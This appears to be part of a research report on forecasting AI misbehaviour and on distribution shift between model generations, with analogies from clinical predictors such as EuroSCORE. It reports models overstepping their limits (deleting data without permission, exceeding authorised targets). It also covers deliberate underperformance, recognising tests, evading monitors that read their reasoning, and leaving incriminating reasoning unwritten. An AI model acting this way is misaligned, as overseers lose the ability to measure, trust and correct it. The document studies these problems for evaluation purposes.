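Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 AI models from four companies. Eleven of these also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This shows that the two tests agree, but nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' real misbehaviour rates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

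### Forecasts published with later releases

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind in its system cards. In April 2026, it predicted in the GPT-5.5 card that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. It warned that the estimates were experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI published these forecasts before release, so comparing them with outcomes afterwards could have been the first clean test of the method. But by July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible. The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both in the same way, so most of the fall probably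 came from the change in measurement. OpenAI says it will prioritise checking past forecasts. A simple way to do this would be to keep a frozen copy of the old simulation and graders and run them again after release.

The July card gives a partial check. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on conversations from that model's own users, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This measures only how well the simulation reproduces ChatGPT, because the model and the conversations were the same in the simulation and the real deployment.

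OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It compared simulations of both models, which removes biases that affect them equally. However, it counted a change as significant at the 10% level without adjusting for the number of categories, so it would expect about two false alarms among 20 categories in which nothing had changed.

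OpenAI has roughly checked one forecast against actual use. The coding simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using it, monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude". OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison. Some of the simulated sessions also came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not made entirely in advance.

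In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) predicted that Astra would show less severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That difference is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of AI models. Newer AI models seem to recognise tests more often, and replaying real work has not entirely prevented this.

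To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The check can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitor judges misbehaviour largely by reading that reasoning, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

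## What changes between model generations and how predictors are updated

Astra's tendency to recognise tests is one of several things that can differ between the AI models researchers use to build a predictor and the model they want a forecast for. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift. A predictor can stay accurate despite some shifts, but others make it worse than having no predictor.

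### What can shift

If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, the data follow

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the mix of cases, and P(y | x) is the risk for a case with inputs x. If only the mix changes, a predictor that gives the correct risk for each case will stay correct, even if the total number of events changes. If the risks change, its predictions will be wrong until someone corrects them.

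Hospitals differ in their mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The predictors' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

A new training recipe changes the mix of AI models that a predictor is applied to. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026 and came out of advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research. No AI model in an older dataset has that combination, so a predictor has to extrapolate, and the old data can't show whether its risk estimates still hold. New tools can also take a model outside the range of the old data, without any retraining.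 OpenAI writes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Forecasts should therefore cover an AI model together with its tools.

The way researchers measure the inputs can change too. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated a million people whose risk depended on one input, x, and then replaced x with a different measurement of the same thing:

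w = ψ + θx + ε

Here ψ shifts every measurement by the same amount, θ stretches or compresses them, and ε is random noise. Noise worsened the ranking most, and in the worst scenario the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A constant shift hardly affected the ranking but made the forecasts too high or too low on average. Van Calster's group points out that even a more careful measurement can make forecasts worse, because the weights suit the old, cruder one.

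Elicitation can improve between model generations. If testers get more out of the next AI model than they got out of earlier ones, perhaps by giving it more inference compute, it will score higher for the same underlying ability. A predictor built on the old scores will then overestimate the danger.

A score can also change when the scoring rule and the model's knowledge stay the same. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on what an AI model could do. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right, for a score of 70%. If its successor knows exactly as much but refuses 60 questions, it will get 20 of the other 40 right and score 80%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer of Astra's system card suspects that counting refusals as successes produced the few large rises in the model's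 biology scores.

An outcome can also become more or less common among cases with the same inputs. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) used a predictor of death within a year to study 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario. For patients with the same inputs, the odds of death were 11% lower in 2004–05 than in 1999–2001. The risk for one reference patient also ranged from about 17% to 29% across 95% of hospitals.

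Changes between AI models can be far larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models went beyond their authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. The rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A predictor that had learned the average risk from Sol would have badly overestimated Astra's risk on this test. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

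Finally, an input can lose its connection with the outcome. In the heart-failure data, liver cirrhosis roughly tripled the odds of death in the earlier period but raised them by only 12% in the later one. The effect of cirrhosis may not really have changed, because Austin and colleagues tested 11 inputs, and chance alone would produce a difference this striking about a quarter of the time. The other ten effects held steady. There is more evidence of change in heart surgery. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that poor left ventricular function and operations on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than a fixed predictor assumed.

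### When an AI model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, can break the connection between a test score and later behaviour.

Suppose an AI model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate m when it does not recognise them, and misbehaves at rate m′ when it does. The measured rate is then

(1 − a)m + am′

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it does not recognise as tests (m) and in none of those it does (m′). If it recognises 10% of tests, the measured rate is 1.8%. If its successor recognises 60% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 0.8%. A predictor built on the first AI model would forecast less than half as much misbehaviour for the second, although the rate in real use would be unchanged. The error could go the other way if recognising that nothing was at stake in a test made an AI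 model misbehave more.

Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests more often than Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, concludes that future versions of Astra will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. A few releases are not enough to prove this. More importantly for forecasting, Mowshowitz notes that the two Astras scored about the same on most alignment tests, and argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, an unchanged score means that behaviour has got worse.

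A developer could add awareness to the predictor as another input. However, the usual measure counts only the awareness that an AI model writes down in its reasoning, and the share it leaves unwritten may also change between generations. Nobody can directly observe the quantity *a* in the formula.

### EuroSCORE and kidney injury

The best-documented case of drift in medicine is EuroSCORE, the predictor of death after heart surgery. Researchers followed its forecasts over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

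| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

On a logarithmic scale, rising forecasts account for about 45% of the halving in the ratio, and falling deaths for 55%. Forecasts rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports the same pattern from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, the average forecast rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

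EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed the forecasts go from 1.4 to 2.7 times the true death rate.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) compared several methods of predicting kidney injury. It built predictors from patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tracked the predictors' performance until 2012. The AUROCs stayed around 0.75, but every predictor increasingly overestimated the risk as the true rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), found that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

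AI developers shouldn't take that last result as a reason to prefer flexible methods, which did worse than logistic regression on the more capable AI models in Chen's capability-split test.

Drift may also come from problems in data handling. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration worsened before discrimination did, and that the decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and similar faults than with changes in the patients. An AI developer should therefore log every change to its test software and graders, since such changes prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

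### Four ways to update a predictor

The smallest correction is to shift the intercept, which multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same number:

logit(p_new) = a + logit(p_old)

For EuroSCORE at the end of the period, *a* would have been roughly −1.05, which would have lowered the average forecast from 7.6% to 2.8%. A single correction at the start would have fixed the forecasts for 2001, but by 2011 the average forecast would have been about 5.6%, twice the observed rate.

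Resetting a predictor's baseline risk can work well. Luijken's group tested a Chinese diabetes predictor on 15,464 people in Japan, where the disease was less than a third as common. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.47, and resetting the baseline risk brought it to 1.02 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.18).

If the forecasts are too extreme or too close together, researchers can also rescale the slope, as they did for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour predictor. If the meaning of particular inputs has changed, they can refit every weight. The most drastic option is to rebuild the predictor with new inputs.

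Each of these needs more data than the one before, or at least as much. Riley's criteria give a rough idea of how much. For the earlier example of an outcome that occurs in 20% of cases and inputs of modest strength, the minimums are:

| Update | New cases | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | 246 | 49 |
| Shift the intercept and rescale the slope | 246 | 49 |
| Refit four inputs | 360 | 72 |
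| Rebuild, choosing from 40 candidate inputs | about 3,600 | about 720 |

Testing the updated predictor takes further cases.

For rare misbehaviour it is easier to count events directly. With d events, the 95% confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio extends by a factor of about e^(1.96/√d) in each direction. Eight events are therefore enough to estimate the average within a factor of two, and about 116 are enough to estimate it within 20%. If an AI model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, observing that many events takes about 80,000 and 1.2 million replies respectively. A large developer can collect that many replies in a short time, so shifting the intercept is realistic for forecasts about replies, but not for forecasts about whole AI models, where even 49 events are too many to collect.

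A team with few events can apply only part of the apparent shift. If the log odds have typically moved by τ between generations, a reasonable share to apply is

τ² / (τ² + 1/d)

When τ is 0.5, the share is 50% with four events and 90% with 36. Estimating τ is difficult because a team needs a record of several generations.

Statisticians usually advise against going straight to a full refit. New samples are often small, and *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a refit which discards the old data may overfit. Hickey and colleagues favour either periodic refitting or a dynamic predictor, which combines data from old and recent surgical operations and changes smoothly. The choice of method may matter less than updating the predictor at all. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison on EuroSCORE in which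 several updating methods gave similar improvements. Davis and colleagues add that the timing of updates should respond to periods of rapid drift, not just follow a yearly schedule.

EuroSCORE's developers eventually rebuilt it. *EuroSCORE II* reports that the older versions predicted death rates of 5.8% and 7.57% in the new data, where 3.9% of patients died. In a test on 5,553 patients, the rebuilt version predicted a death rate of 3.95%, and the actual rate was 4.18%. That test used a subset of the same data, so it could not show how long the improvement would last. Twelve years after the 2010 recalibration, a notice on the EuroSCORE website said that the predictor needed recalibrating again. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a review from July 2026, mentions a newly developed EuroSCORE 3.

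*Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* describes how researchers in 2026 re-estimated the predictor on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations and tested it on 16,374 Swedish ones, where it had better calibration and discrimination than the original.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

Researchers can get some idea of how well a predictor will work in a new setting before anyone uses it there. Van Calster and colleagues recommend internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers build the predictor on data from all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. They then build the final predictor on all the data. The spread of the results matters more than the average, because it indicates how wrong the predictor could be at a new hospital.

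For AI, the groups left out would be developers or model generations. Leaving out Anthropic, for example, would test whether a predictor built on AI models from OpenAI, Google and others works on models made with a training recipe not represented in its data. Ordinary cross-validation cannot test that, because it puts some of Anthropic's models on each side of the split.

Holding out a generation of AI models for testing needs more care, since a predictor built partly on 2026 models has an unfair advantage in forecasting those of 2025. A fair test builds the predictor on all generations up to a given one and applies it to the next, as Pimpale's team did with release dates.

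The results will be rough because there are few developers and generations. Suppose researchers leave out each of five developers in turn, and the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the five tests. A 95% prediction interval for a sixth developer then extends by a factor of about 3.4 in each direction. With 24 groups and the same standard deviation, the factor would be 2.3.

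### Many outside tests or repeated local ones

Statisticians disagree about how to test a predictor that will be used under new conditions. Van Calster and colleagues argue that validation is never finished, so promising predictors need many external tests, in many places and over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude from the same evidence, in *All models are local*, that external validation is the wrong test and perhaps unnecessary.

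Their main reason is that many clinical predictors use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order, so these predictors should not be expected to work everywhere. They write that if a readmission predictor did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also object that researchers often choose external datasets because the data are available, and that a good AUROC elsewhere does not show that a predictor helps anyone.

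One proposal would replace external validation with recurring local validation. Before using a predictor, each hospital would test it on its own past patients. It would then run the predictor in silent mode, recording forecasts without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what happens. The hospital would adjust the predictor to fit and repeat the checks for as long as the predictor is in use. Epic moved in this direction when it let hospitals tune version 2 of its sepsis predictor, but the same score still meant different things at different sites.

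The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Van Calster's group also recommends a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They differ on whether results from elsewhere are worth much. For a hospital with years of records, Youssef and colleagues have a strong case, because those records are the best evidence about its patients.

An AI developer is in a different position because a new model has no record of past use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If OpenAI had checked a forecast for GPT-6 Astra between 7 and 21 days after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, it would have had 54 days to use the corrected predictor before the successor's release. A forecast of whether a serious incident would occur within six months could not have been fully checked until long after the successor was released.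 Local validation would not have been ready for the decision to release GPT-6 Astra in either case.

At that point, the only record of forecasts and outcomes comes from other AI models, which is the kind of evidence Van Calster's group wants more of. Recurring local validation is still useful after release for deciding when to tighten safeguards and for adding to the record used for the next forecast. A developer can also do some of this validation before release by letting its own staff use the AI model, although staff are an unusual group of users.

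Outside testers have even less time. For one assessment of biological risks, SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It had time to run tests but not to find out whether the results predicted anything.

### When people act on the forecast

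A forecast can become inaccurate because developers act on it. Suppose a predictor correctly gives each of 100 AI models a 30% chance of a serious incident, and the developers respond with safeguards that prevent two-thirds of incidents. About ten incidents occur instead of 30, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.33.

Updating a predictor on results obtained with extra safeguards in place can do harm. Suppose the safeguards reduce a 30% risk to 10%, and a team recalibrates its forecast to match. If the next developer sees 10% and decides to omit the safeguards, the true risk is 30% again. The same danger exists in hospitals. The protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction* anticipates that using T-MACS, a predictor that helps emergency departments assess possible heart attacks, will change both the mix of patients and the link between inputs and outcome.

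A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors stop treating patients whose predicted survival is poor, those patients will die, and the predictor will look accurate even if many could have lived. This is one reason to be wary of using the head-injury predictors mentioned earlier to limit treatment. In AI, a developer may run more tests after a high forecast and so find more misbehaviour, or stop looking after a low one.

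No statistical correction can recover the missing outcomes from the results alone, because they depend on what the safeguards prevented. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state that a forecast applies under the care patients actually receive, and to use a causal or comparative study to find out what an action achieves. For an AI developer, that means recording which safeguards were on, and when, next to each forecast. Running a predictor without showing its forecasts to anyone who could act on them would avoid the problem, but no responsible developer would withhold a forecast of catastrophe to get cleaner data.

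Developers can also switch off the safeguards in a copy of the model. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Comparing such versions gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk. If safeguards cut the risk to a third, an observed rate of 10% implies a rate of about 30% without them. But this estimate comes from tests, and real attackers may get around safeguards that stop a tester.

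Training against a predictor damages it in a different way, because the training can change the score without changing the behaviour. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate safety classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The improvement may well be real, but a perfect score is weaker evidence once the developer has tried to fix the reported failures.

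The obvious precaution is to keep some tests from the people who train the model. OpenAI's revised card for GPT-6 Astra now identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. This is helpful because the model cannot have learned to pass those tests during training. The protection lasts for one generation unless the developer also keeps the tests out of the next round of training.

### Step changes

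Every method of updating a predictor relies on the assumption that the next generation will differ from the last by about as much as earlier generations differed from each other. A step change breaks that assumption. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra a significant step up in cybersecurity and classed it as its first model to reach the Critical level. Recalibrating a predictor on Astra's predecessors would not have helped much, because none of them had reached that level.

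A jump in one field may not show in another. The LessWrong reviewer lowered their estimate of Astra's abilities because its biology scores moved so little. SecureBio likewise found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities and no distinct step change. These results are reassuring about two finished AI models but are poor evidence about the next one. Even after ten generations without a jump, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one in the eleventh would be 26%.

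Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

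In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt seems justified, because tests of a finished model can reveal a step change only after it has happened. They may still miss it if the model deliberately does badly, which Mowshowitz worries about with GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores. A developer that waits for a test to show the step change will have only the weeks before release to build safeguards.
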